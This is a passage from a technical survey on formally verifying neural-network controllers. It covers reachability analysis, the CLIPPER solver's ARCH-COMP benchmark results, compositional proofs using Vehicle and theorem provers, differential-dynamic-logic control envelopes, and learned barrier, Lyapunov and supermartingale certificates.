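Errors can build up with every step, so shortening the chain of steps may help. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward analysis from the initial states with backward analysis from the goal or the unsafe set.

For example, the cart with its original disturbance of up to 0.1 has the goal |x| ≤ 0.3. One step before the goal, the cart must be within 0.4 of the centre to guarantee that it reaches the goal, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. Two steps before, it must be within 0.6. Going forwards from |x| ≤ 1, the cart is within 0.6 of the centre after one step. The forward set therefore fits inside the backward set, which proves that the cart is in the goal after three steps. The forward analysis covers the first step, and the backward analysis covers the other two.

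The backward set for a goal should contain only states that must reach it whatever the disturbance does, so the verifier has to underestimate the set if it cannot compute it exactly. The backward set for an unsafe set should contain every state that might reach it, so there the verifier has to overestimate. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) proves avoidance by showing that the forward set never overlaps the unsafe set's backward set. Backward sets are difficult to compute because many different inputs to a network can produce the same output, so backward analysis has received much less attention than forward analysis.

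### One graph for the network and the dynamics

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues present CLIPPER, a solver designed to combine the joint reasoning of combinatorial solvers with the speed of network verifiers. It represents each time step as a small graph. The current state feeds into a copy of the network and a set of nodes for the curved terms in the dynamics, and a linear node adds up the results to give the next state. Chaining 50 of these graphs gives one large graph from the initial state to step 50, so a verifier can treat the whole closed loop much like a single deep network.

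Linear bound propagation needs one plane below and one plane above every curved term. CLIPPER starts from the piecewise bounds that OvertPoly uses. It picks a slope for the lower plane and shifts the plane down until it lies on or below the piecewise lower bound at every grid point. It shifts the upper plane up in the same way until it lies on or above the piecewise upper bound. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can tune the slope as α-CROWN does.

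If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem. It can fix the state of a unit in the network, as other branch-and-bound verifiers do, or cut the range of a state variable at any time step. For x² on [−1, 1], a cut at 0 gives the two chords described above. Cutting the range of the car's heading at step 15 tightens the bounds on every term at that step that depends on the heading. CLIPPER estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound and chooses the one with the largest estimated improvement.

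By default, the solver reduces the reachable states to a box after each step, which discards the relations between variables and between steps. Where the check fails, it instead carries linear bounds back to the initial state, which gives a tighter result but takes more computation.

In a test with 96 pieces per problem, cutting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting only the initial states, and took 15 to 25% longer. CLIPPER never split a network unit on any of the benchmarks, so that option remains untested in practice. The benchmark networks are small, and most of the looseness came from the dynamics. On the unicycle, only 7 of the 500 units had an uncertain state in the first pass.

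### Results on twelve benchmark problems

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous systems. The problems have between 2 and 12 state variables and run for 10 to 50 steps. TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. In the table, times are in seconds and a dash means the tool reached no result. Where the specification fails, the time is for computing the reachable sets.

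| Problem | Specification | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | holds | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| TORA 1 | holds | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
| TORA 2 | fails | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| TORA 3 | fails | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Unicycle | holds | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Single pendulum | fails | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
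| Airplane | fails | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – |
| Attitude control | holds | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Quadrotor | holds | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | holds | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | holds | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | holds | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |

CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems, CORA 8 and immrax 7. CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify handled 4 each. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify support only 4 of the problems, mostly because the controllers in the others contain units other than ReLU.

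The lead is smaller if one counts only proofs. CLIPPER certified 6 of the 8 specifications that hold and CORA certified 5. None of the tools could prove the quadrotor or docking specifications, which are counted as holding only because random sampling found no violation.

CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, where the vehicle's heading changes. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to wrapping error, which CLIPPER incurs by storing its sets as boxes and has to offset with more splitting. CORA failed on the airplane and on attitude control, which have 12 and 6 state variables.

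### The proof covers the discretised model

In the original problems, time is continuous, and the system moves smoothly between the controller's regularly spaced updates. CLIPPER works only in discrete time, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced the smooth motion with forward Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change at the start of a step stays constant until the end. The resulting proofs cover this simplified model only at its time steps, and the model can behave quite differently from the original.

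In TORA, for example, a frictionless spring keeps x₁² + x₂² constant, where x₁ is the cart's position and x₂ its velocity in suitable units. An Euler step of size δ gives x₁ + δx₂ and x₂ − δx₁, and the sum of their squares is (1 + δ²)(x₁² + x₂²), so each step adds energy that the real system would not gain. In TORA 2 and 3, δ is 0.5, which over ten steps triples the state's distance from the origin, from about 0.9 to 2.7. Both specifications fail because every point of the goal is within 0.93 of the origin and the rotating weight is too weak to bring the state back that far.

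Both specifications hold in continuous time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the next edition of the competition, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach all proved them. The single pendulum also fails in the Euler model, but three of the four tools verified the original model. The exception was immrax, which assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at intervals, and the controller does violate the specification under that assumption.

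The model certified for TORA 1 must differ from the one printed in Akinwande and colleagues' paper. The paper lists a time step of 1 second, and the specification requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2. From the middle of the initial set, the Euler formula takes the cart's position from 0.65 to 0, then to −1.33, then to about −2.65, which is out of bounds. No controller could prevent this, because the weight can change the cart's velocity by at most 0.1 per step. If the tools used a shorter step, 20 steps cover less than the 20 seconds that the original problem requires.

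The conversion to discrete time also affects the comparison between tools. CROWN-Reach has no discrete mode, so Akinwande and colleagues modified its source code, and the modified version handled 4 of the 12 problems. In the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach and CORA each settled 11 of the same 12 in continuous time. The table is therefore fair evidence about discrete-time analysis, but it doesn't show that CLIPPER can verify more of the original problems than its competitors.

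### The 2026 competition

The 2026 edition used the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, some with several instances, and the four tools' results were almost unchanged. The main improvement was speed, with JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum problem falling from 40 minutes to 14.

No tool verified the quadrotor in discrete time, but CORA and CROWN-Reach both did in continuous time. The quadrotor has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within 5 seconds, starting from a range of positions and velocities. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the initial states into 1,024 boxes and took 3,466 seconds.

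VerticalCAS is a closed-loop benchmark with networks related to those of ACAS Xu. Its controller advises a pilot to climb or descend, using nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The intruder starts about 130 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it, and the specification requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the separation holds at an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the separation holds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the recommended acceleration range, but not if the pilot always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closer together.

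These proofs go further than those about single advisories, but they still simplify the problem because the full specification covers every sequence of accelerations the pilot might choose, while the tools checked only one fixed rule for choosing them. Picking the most dangerous acceleration at each step doesn't necessarily produce the most dangerous sequence, since each choice can also change the advice that follows. A violation here doesn't mean a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

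The two navigation problems show how much training can affect verification, though they compare only one pair of networks. Both have the same robot, obstacle and goal, and their networks are the same size. The first network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second on whole sets of states at a time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the second.

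Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, making them far smaller than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. In a closed loop, the verifier has to bound the network again at every time step, each time starting from a set that already contains the errors of earlier steps.

### What an inconclusive result means

When a tool can't complete a proof, it reports the problem as inconclusive or unknown. Either its over-approximation overlapped the unsafe set or didn't fit inside the goal, or the computation failed or ran out of time. The overlap may consist entirely of states the system can never reach, as it did for the cart with the crude bounds.

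In several cases in the competition, tools got different results on the same system only because their precision differed. JuliaReach couldn't verify the quadrotor, but CORA and CROWN-Reach did. CORA returned "unknown" for one of the double-pendulum controllers, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved safe.

Spacecraft docking remains unsolved. In CORA's analysis, the simulated runs stay stable while the computed set of reachable states diverges. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. Also, at one corner of the initial set, the spacecraft starts at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so overestimating its speed by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded with the range of initial velocities halved.

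To show that a system is unsafe, a tool must find an actual run that violates the specification. CORA looks for one by simulation. Because simulation has numerical errors, CORA then repeats the run with reachability analysis to confirm that the violation is real.

An inconclusive result isn't evidence of safety either. Earlier work on an emergency braking system divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues also studied this system and proved 1,116 of those cells safe, some because the car would roll to a stop before the obstacle even if the controller never braked. The other 2,752 are still undecided, and some may be unsafe.

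## How can a proof cover unlimited time?

An inductive invariant covers unlimited time, whereas reachability analysis stops at a fixed horizon, and each further step takes more computation and adds error. For the cart with a trained network, a verifier bounded the network's output, and one line of arithmetic showed that any controller whose output stays within that bound keeps the cart in the invariant.

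Daggitt and colleagues call this the compositional approach. For a system W(S(N)) with a safety property Φ, it needs a property ψ of the network for which two claims hold:

- ψ(N);
- for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

A network verifier proves the first claim, and a person proves the second in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof its user writes. Because the second claim covers every function f, its proof doesn't depend on the network's weights. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to verify ψ(N) again.

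### The crosswind car

The crosswind car is small enough to work through in full. The road extends 3 units to either side of its centre line. Let p be the car's position across the road, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the latest sensor reading. At each step the wind shifts by d, the car moves, the sensor takes a new reading with error e′, and the network returns a change in velocity u:

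- w′ = w + d, with |d| ≤ 1
- p′ = p + v + w′
- s′ = p′ + e′, with |e′| ≤ 0.25
- v′ = v + u, where u = N(s′, s)

The property ψ requires that |u + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The expression 2s′ − s equals s′ + (s′ − s), which is the car's predicted next position if it keeps moving as it did in the last step. A controller that returned s − 2s′ would cancel the predicted displacement, and ψ requires the network's output to differ from that value by less than 1.25.

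The proof uses the sum p + v + w, the position the car would reach at the next step if the wind didn't shift. The invariant is that |p| < 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2. A car at rest on the centre line in still air, with a sensor reading of 0, satisfies all three conditions. Suppose all three hold at some step.

1. The next position is p′ = (p + v + w) + d. Its magnitude is less than 2 + 1 = 3, so the car is still on the road.
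2. Both readings are within 0.25 of positions on the road, so they lie between −3.25 and 3.25 and ψ applies. Hence u = s − 2s′ + r for some r with |r| < 1.25.
3. The new sum is p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + (v + w′) + u. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, this equals 2p′ − p + u. Substituting for u gives r + (s − p) − 2(s′ − p′), which is r plus one old sensor error minus two new ones. Its magnitude is less than 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2.

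All three parts hold again, so by induction the car never leaves the road.

The invariant doesn't limit the wind, which may strengthen by 1 at every step and reach 100 after a hundred steps. The car's velocity can also grow without limit as it steers against the wind, but the sum of the velocity and the wind speed stays bounded. A verifier that stored a separate interval for each variable would lose that relation, and its sets would grow at every step.

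Of the 3 units of road on each side, the wind shift takes up 1 and three sensor errors take up 0.75, which leaves 1.25 as the network's tolerance. If the sensor error could reach 0.4 instead of 0.25, the tolerance would fall to 0.8.

### One specification in three forms

In practice the two claims often refer to different quantities. Before each reading reaches the network, the car's software rescales it from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1. In these units the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and ψ becomes |y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4| < 1.25, where x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled readings and y is the output. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two kinds of proof. The usual workaround is to write the property three times, once each for the training software, the network verifier and the theorem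 prover, and trust that the versions agree.

Vehicle is a language in which the user writes ψ once, in metres, along with the rescaling. Its compiler produces the other versions:

- **A training loss.** The compiler turns the true-or-false property into a number that measures how badly the network violates it. Training pushes this number down but doesn't guarantee that ψ holds, so somebody still has to verify the result.
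- **Queries for Marabou, a network verifier.** The car needs two, one for each side of the bound. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle translates it back into metres. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Vehicle rejects any specification that would need others.
- **Code for a theorem prover.** This declares the network as a function without giving its weights, and states that it satisfies ψ.

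Vehicle at first exported only to Agda. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues added support for Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, a commercial prover that banks use. Supporting each prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with about 64,000 for the links to training and verification. They proved the crosswind car safe in all four provers.

### What the provers take on trust

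None of the four theorem provers checks ψ(N), because even loading a large trained network into one is impractical. The prover instead accepts the result from Vehicle, which accepts it from Marabou.

| Prover | How ψ(N) enters the proof | Can check Vehicle's stored result |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | A postulated function, with a call to Vehicle in place of a proof of ψ | Yes |
| Rocq | An axiom about a function with no definition | Yes |
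| Isabelle/HOL | An assumption that applies only within a named part of the theory | No |
| Imandra | An axiom about a function with no definition | No |

The stored result includes a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does. If somebody retrains the network after verification, the hashes no longer match and the proof in Agda fails. Users of Isabelle/HOL and Imandra have to track such changes themselves.

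A bug in Marabou could be worse. If Marabou wrongly reported ψ(N) as proved, all four provers would still accept the safety theorem. The theorem would remain true of every function that satisfies ψ, but the car's network would not be one of them.

The proof also relies on Vehicle's compiler. Its developers proved in Agda that the translations into losses and verifier queries are sound. For the translation into prover code, the 2026 paper gives only a short written argument, which assumes that the compiler's type checker and several other parts are correct. The Agda version also replaces real numbers with fractions, which is sound for ReLU networks but not for networks that use functions such as tanh.

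A verifier could remove much of this dependence by producing a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a theorem prover can check. Imandra already has a verified checker for such certificates, and Daggitt and colleagues plan to connect it to Vehicle.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

The crosswind model uses discrete time steps, but a drug concentration changes continuously between doses. Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq to study a device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network receives the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The concentration must never exceed a limit C_safe.

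In their model, a single dose D produces this concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D kₐ / (V (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration rises to a peak at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The proof requires the interval between doses to be at least t*, so the concentration from each dose has peaked by the time the next is given.

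That restriction leads to a simple ψ. If c is the concentration when the device gives a dose, the network must ensure that

c + C(N(x), t*) ≤ C_safe.

After the dose, the drug already in the blood can only decline from c, and the new dose can add at most its peak. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The induction is over doses, but the bound also holds at every moment between them.

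With the constants in the published Rocq file (kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and C_safe = 30), the drug concentration peaks after 0.25 time units, and each unit of the dose adds about 0.0415 to the peak. A patient with no drug in the blood could receive at most about 720 units, and a patient whose concentration is already 15 could receive half of that. Since the formula for the peak contains exponentials, Vehicle uses decimal bounds on them, and Rocq proves that the bounds are correct. The whole Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long.

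The network has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 units. The team trained it with Vehicle's loss to show that some network can meet the specification, then verified it with Marabou. The verification doesn't show that the device would treat anyone effectively, because a network that gave almost no drug could also satisfy ψ.

Two details of the published version weaken the result slightly. First, the formula for the total concentration counts only the doses that the device gives, so it leaves out any drug already in the blood, even though that drug affects the network's first decision. Second, for concentrations in the top 1% of the safe range, the exported file bounds the dose only below 0.001, whereas ψ would require it to shrink to zero at the limit. A patient exactly at the limit could therefore go over it by about 0.00004. This excess is medically negligible, but the file doesn't quite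 establish the premise that the theorem needs. Daggitt and colleagues explain that they had to adapt the specification because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities.

### From a control envelope to a network specification

For the car and the medical device, people worked out ψ by hand. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives ψ from an existing safety proof. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving properties of programs that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α, which may contain differential equations. KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for this logic.

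The approach starts with a control envelope, a rule that gives the allowed actions in each state without choosing among them. The main example is cruise control behind a car that drives at constant speed. Let g be the gap between the cars and v the rate at which it changes, which is negative when the gap is closing. If B is the follower's maximum braking, the follower needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing the gap. The invariant is therefore g > 0 and g ≥ v²/(2B).

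Full braking is always allowed. Any other acceleration a, counted as positive when it helps to open the gap, must preserve the invariant until the next decision, at most T later:

g + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

Teuber and colleagues set B = 100 and T = 0.1. Suppose the gap is 10 and closing at 40, so the follower needs a distance of 8. If it coasts, the gap shrinks to 6 and it still needs 8, so coasting violates the envelope. If it brakes fully, the gap shrinks to 6.5, but the closing speed falls to 30 and it needs only 4.5. A further condition rules out a collision during the interval.

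The method has three steps:

1. Prove in KeYmaera X that every controller within the envelope is safe, using an invariant.
2. Use a tool called ModelPlex to turn the envelope into a formula that is true only for allowed actions. (Engineers can also use such formulas as runtime monitors.)
3. Use a network verifier to search for a state in the invariant where the network's action makes the formula false.

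If there is no such state, the network chooses only actions that the envelope allows. Every run of the system with the network is then also a possible run with the envelope, and the first step already proved all of those runs safe. Here ψ is the statement that the network chooses an allowed action in every state of the invariant.

The guarantee covers unlimited time but only a limited range of values. A network trained on gaps of up to 100 may behave arbitrarily at 150. Teuber and colleagues therefore add to the environment model a test that discards any run once it leaves a chosen range. For cruise control, the gap must stay between 0 and 100 and the relative speed between −200 and 200. If the follower drops 101 behind, the proof no longer covers what the network does, so a real car would need another controller at that distance.

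### Checking conditions that aren't linear

The cruise control formula contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Mosaic, the algorithm Teuber and colleagues developed for this problem, first encloses each polynomial condition between linear ones. For speeds from 0 to 100, for example, it could replace v²/(2B) with 12.5 when v ≤ 50 and with 50 when v is larger. A car closing at 40 with a gap of 10 then satisfies the exact condition, which requires a gap of 8, but not the approximate one, which requires 12.5.

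Mosaic then cuts the input space into tiles that don't overlap, each with linear conditions on the inputs and a list of unsafe outputs. Without this grouping, a verifier might have to explore the same inputs many times. For one aircraft network, a naive expansion could produce 39 trillion combinations of conditions, but Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

Because a linear query is an approximation, a counterexample to it may be false. Mosaic checks the counterexample by taking the whole region around it where every ReLU unit keeps the same state and the network is therefore linear. An SMT solver can then test the exact polynomial conditions in that region, with only the network's few inputs as unknowns. This makes the method complete as well as sound for piecewise-linear networks within the chosen range.

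### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise control network with four layers of 64 ReLU units. The verifier found unsafe actions for about 3% of the network's inputs, and simulations from those regions ended in crashes. They retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. The retrained network passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, for which they propose an emergency braking system. This check took 124 seconds, not counting the human work on the envelope.

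They also tried four reachability tools from the 2022 ARCH-COMP on 0.009% of the same states. Only one, NNV, proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the tools also had to analyse the car's motion, which the envelope proof had already covered.

The aircraft study examined networks for the same task as VerticalCAS, with 270 ReLU units each. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe for this problem in differential dynamic logic. They checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory, with the intruder in level flight and between 6 and 40 seconds away. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, the aircraft has been told to climb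 and the network reverses the advice, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

The two successes do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and both networks have counterexamples when the intruder is also climbing or descending. The system also switches networks after each new advisory, so it may go from either of the two that passed to one that failed.

In the third case, an airship had to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. Under its network's control, it flew 30,000 test steps without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. The test wind was uniformly random and rarely produced the sequences of gusts that expose the fault.

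### Joining the two halves

Daggitt and colleagues (2026) criticise this work because no program confirmed that its two tools used the same formula. KeYmaera X proved the envelope safe, and a separate tool checked the network. Samuel Teuber, the first author of the 2024 paper, is also an author of the 2026 paper. The criticism doesn't affect the mathematics, since Teuber and colleagues proved in 2024 that the two results together imply safety. The risk is an error in copying or translating a formula between the tools.

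The 2024 paper had itself criticized Vehicle for importing only linear properties, which left it unable to handle many realistic physical systems. This is still partly true, because the 2026 version of Vehicle can express nonlinear specifications, but the verifiers that could check them don't yet support the file format Vehicle needs. An engineer therefore has to choose between a machine-checked link and full support for polynomial conditions.

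### Who has to find ψ

No tool described here finds ψ from the safety requirement alone. *Vehicle* expects that finding it will usually take deep expertise in the problem domain. For the crosswind car, ψ requires the network to stay close to s − 2s′, which is already a safe controller. The designer therefore had to know a solution before training began, and the network can only improve on it within the tolerance, perhaps by steering more smoothly. For the medical device, the designer had to see that a minimum interval between doses would make the peaks easy to add up.

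With a control envelope, ψ follows automatically, but someone must supply the envelope and its invariant. Published proofs provide both for some systems, and the tool CESAR can synthesise some envelopes. For a new system, supplying them may well be the most laborious part of the work, although engineers can reuse the result for every network they train afterwards.

The choice of ψ also affects how often verification fails. A strict ψ makes the system proof easier but rules out more networks, including some safe ones. If a network violates ψ, the engineer can retrain it or look for a weaker property that still implies safety. Teuber and colleagues report that the obstacle to further case studies was a shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time.

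## What do learned certificate functions prove?

In the proofs over unlimited time so far, a person had to supply the invariant. A certificate function lets a computer search for one instead. It assigns a number to every state, and if the numbers meet certain conditions, the system is safe or stable. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls such a set of conditions a proof rule. In its general scheme of "neural proofs", the certificate is a neural network trained to satisfy the rule. If the controller is also a network, it chooses the actions, while the certificate network is used only in the proof and never has to run on the device.

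### Barrier functions and safety

A barrier function B is low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones, and no step can take the system from low to high. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state the discrete-time conditions with three thresholds, γ ≤ δ < η:

1. B(x) ≤ γ for every initial state x;
2. B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state x;
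3. if B(x) ≤ δ, then B(x′) ≤ δ for every possible next state x′.

The states with B ≤ δ therefore form an inductive invariant. For the cart, B(x) = |x| works with γ = δ = 1 and η = 1.5. Conversely, any invariant gives a barrier function that is 0 inside the set and 1 outside it, so the two methods can prove the same things. A function is more practical because its values measure how far a candidate is from meeting each condition, and training can reduce that distance. A network can also describe sets that nobody could write down by hand.

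A weaker version of the third condition, called K-induction, requires only that any K consecutive states with B ≤ δ are followed by another such state, provided that the first K states of every run have B ≤ γ. For example, suppose each step takes (x, y) to (2y, x/2). The square with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1 is not invariant, because (1, 1) moves to (2, 0.5). But the system returns to its starting point every two steps, so a run whose first two states lie in the square never leaves it.

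### Lyapunov functions and stability

A barrier function doesn't show that the cart ever gets closer to the centre. For that, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like a store of energy that runs down as the system approaches its resting state x*. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require three things of V on a bounded set S around x*:

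1. V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in S;
2. V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1;
3. the next state from any x in S is also in S.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so every run that starts in S converges to x*. Without a disturbance, the cart follows x′ = 0.5x, and V(x) = x² falls by 75% at each step. With a disturbance of up to 0.1, the second condition fails at the centre, because the cart can move from 0 to 0.1. One could then prove only that the cart ends up near the centre. Yang and colleagues assume that only the initial state is uncertain, so their proofs don't cover gusts.

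The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system converges to x*, and S is a certified part of it. Earlier methods chose a box, required V to decrease everywhere in it, and then took the largest set of the form V < ρ that fit inside. This can leave out many states that converge. Suppose two state variables both shrink by 10% per step and V is the sum of their squares. Every state in the square from −1 to 1 converges, but the largest such set inside it is a disc that covers 79% of the square. With eight variables, the corresponding ball fills only 1.6% of the box.

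Yang and colleagues allow the set V < ρ to extend beyond the box and certify only the part inside it. Their verifier checks that every state in the box with V < ρ has a next state that is in the box and has a sufficiently lower V. In the example, this certifies the whole square.

### Supermartingales and random systems

When the disturbance is random, V may rise on some steps even if it usually falls. The conditions therefore apply to E[V(x′)], the probability-weighted average of V over all possible next states. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

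Suppose V is never negative, is at most 1 at every initial state and at least 100 at every unsafe state, and doesn't increase in expectation. Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. To see why, stop each run when V first reaches 100. At any later time, the expected value of V is still at most 1. If a fraction q of the runs has stopped by then, those runs contribute at least 100q to the average, and the others contribute at least 0 because V is never negative. So 100q ≤ 1. This argument doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the bound holds for unlimited time.

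The general theorem is Ville's inequality: the chance that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ is at most its expected initial value divided by λ. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use it to prove that a system reaches a target with probability at least p before it enters an unsafe state. Their certificate has to meet four conditions:

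1. V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere;
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state;
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
4. E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0, at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.99, the level in the third condition is 100. The fixed decrease ε ensures that the system eventually leaves the states where the decrease is required, because a function that is never negative can't keep falling by ε forever.

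A weak bound on the chance of failure may result from the choice of certificate rather than from the system. Suppose the gusts on the cart follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the cart has to come within 0.3 of the centre before it touches either end of the track at ±1.5. With V(x) = x², the expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.0025, which is lower than x² everywhere outside the target. V is at most 1 initially and 2.25 at the ends of the track, so the chance of failure is at most 1/2.25, or 44%. The function x¹² also meets the conditions, and it reaches about 130 at the ends, which lowers the bound to 0.8%. The true chance is far smaller, since a cart at x = 1 would need a gust of 20 standard deviations to hit the end in one step.

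This guarantee ends when the cart reaches the target. With unbounded gusts, no certificate could give a useful bound over unlimited time.

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) earlier used a simpler certificate without the conditions on initial and unsafe states. This certificate proves that the system reaches the target region with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average from a starting state x₀. For the cart with V(x) = x², ε is 0.065, so the average from x = 1 is at most 15.4 steps. Without gusts, the cart takes two steps. Lechner and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the system can't leave the region once it is inside.

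### The learn-and-check loop

Most of this work finds certificates with the same loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Sample some states and compute where the system goes from each.
2. Train the certificate, and the policy too if it isn't fixed, to reduce a loss that measures how badly the conditions fail at the samples.
3. Run a verifier that searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
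4. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and train again. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

The cart example shows how the loop can run forever. Suppose the cart starts within 0.1 of the centre, its disturbance is again at most 0.1, and the loop searches for an invariant of the form |x| ≤ a, starting with a = 0.1. The verifier finds that a cart at 0.1 can move to 0.15, so the learner raises a to 0.15. From there the cart can reach 0.175, then 0.1875, and so on. The candidates approach 0.2, the smallest valid value of a, but never reach it. If the learner adds a margin of 0.03 each time, it tries 0.18 and then 0.22. From 0.22 the cart can get no further than 0.21, so the third candidate passes. Practical methods also train with margins.

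Only the verifier's final check is a proof, and a certificate that passes it is valid however it was found, even by guessing. A low training loss gives no worst-case guarantee, because a certificate that meets the conditions at a million samples may still fail between them. A verifier that skips part of the region gives no such guarantee either. Yang and colleagues found that a verifier published by Wu and colleagues in 2023 missed some regions for an aircraft model with six state variables, and that a corrected version failed on that model.

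Abate describes work by Rickard and colleagues that replaces the solver's proof with a weaker PAC guarantee for the certificate, based on the training samples alone.

Running a sound verifier in every round takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues instead look for counterexamples during training with a gradient search, which is fast but can miss violations. They run the sound verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training, repeating the check for different values of ρ to find the largest region they can certify.

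### Checking every state

α,β-CROWN treats the policy, the dynamics and the certificate as one large function, bounds it over the box, and splits the box wherever the bounds are too loose. Yang and colleagues report these verification times for their own controllers:

| System | What the controller receives | Variables in the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
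| Vehicle following a path | full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

When the controller doesn't receive the full state, a second network estimates it, and the proof must also cover the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. In the pendulum system where the controller receives only the angle, the motor can supply at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Earlier studies gave the controller the full state and allowed more than eight times the torque needed. With full state information, the certified regions for the pendulum and the vehicle strictly contain those of every earlier method in the comparison. For both quadrotors, the older requirement that V fall everywhere in the box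 made verification impossible, because the gradient search always found violations.

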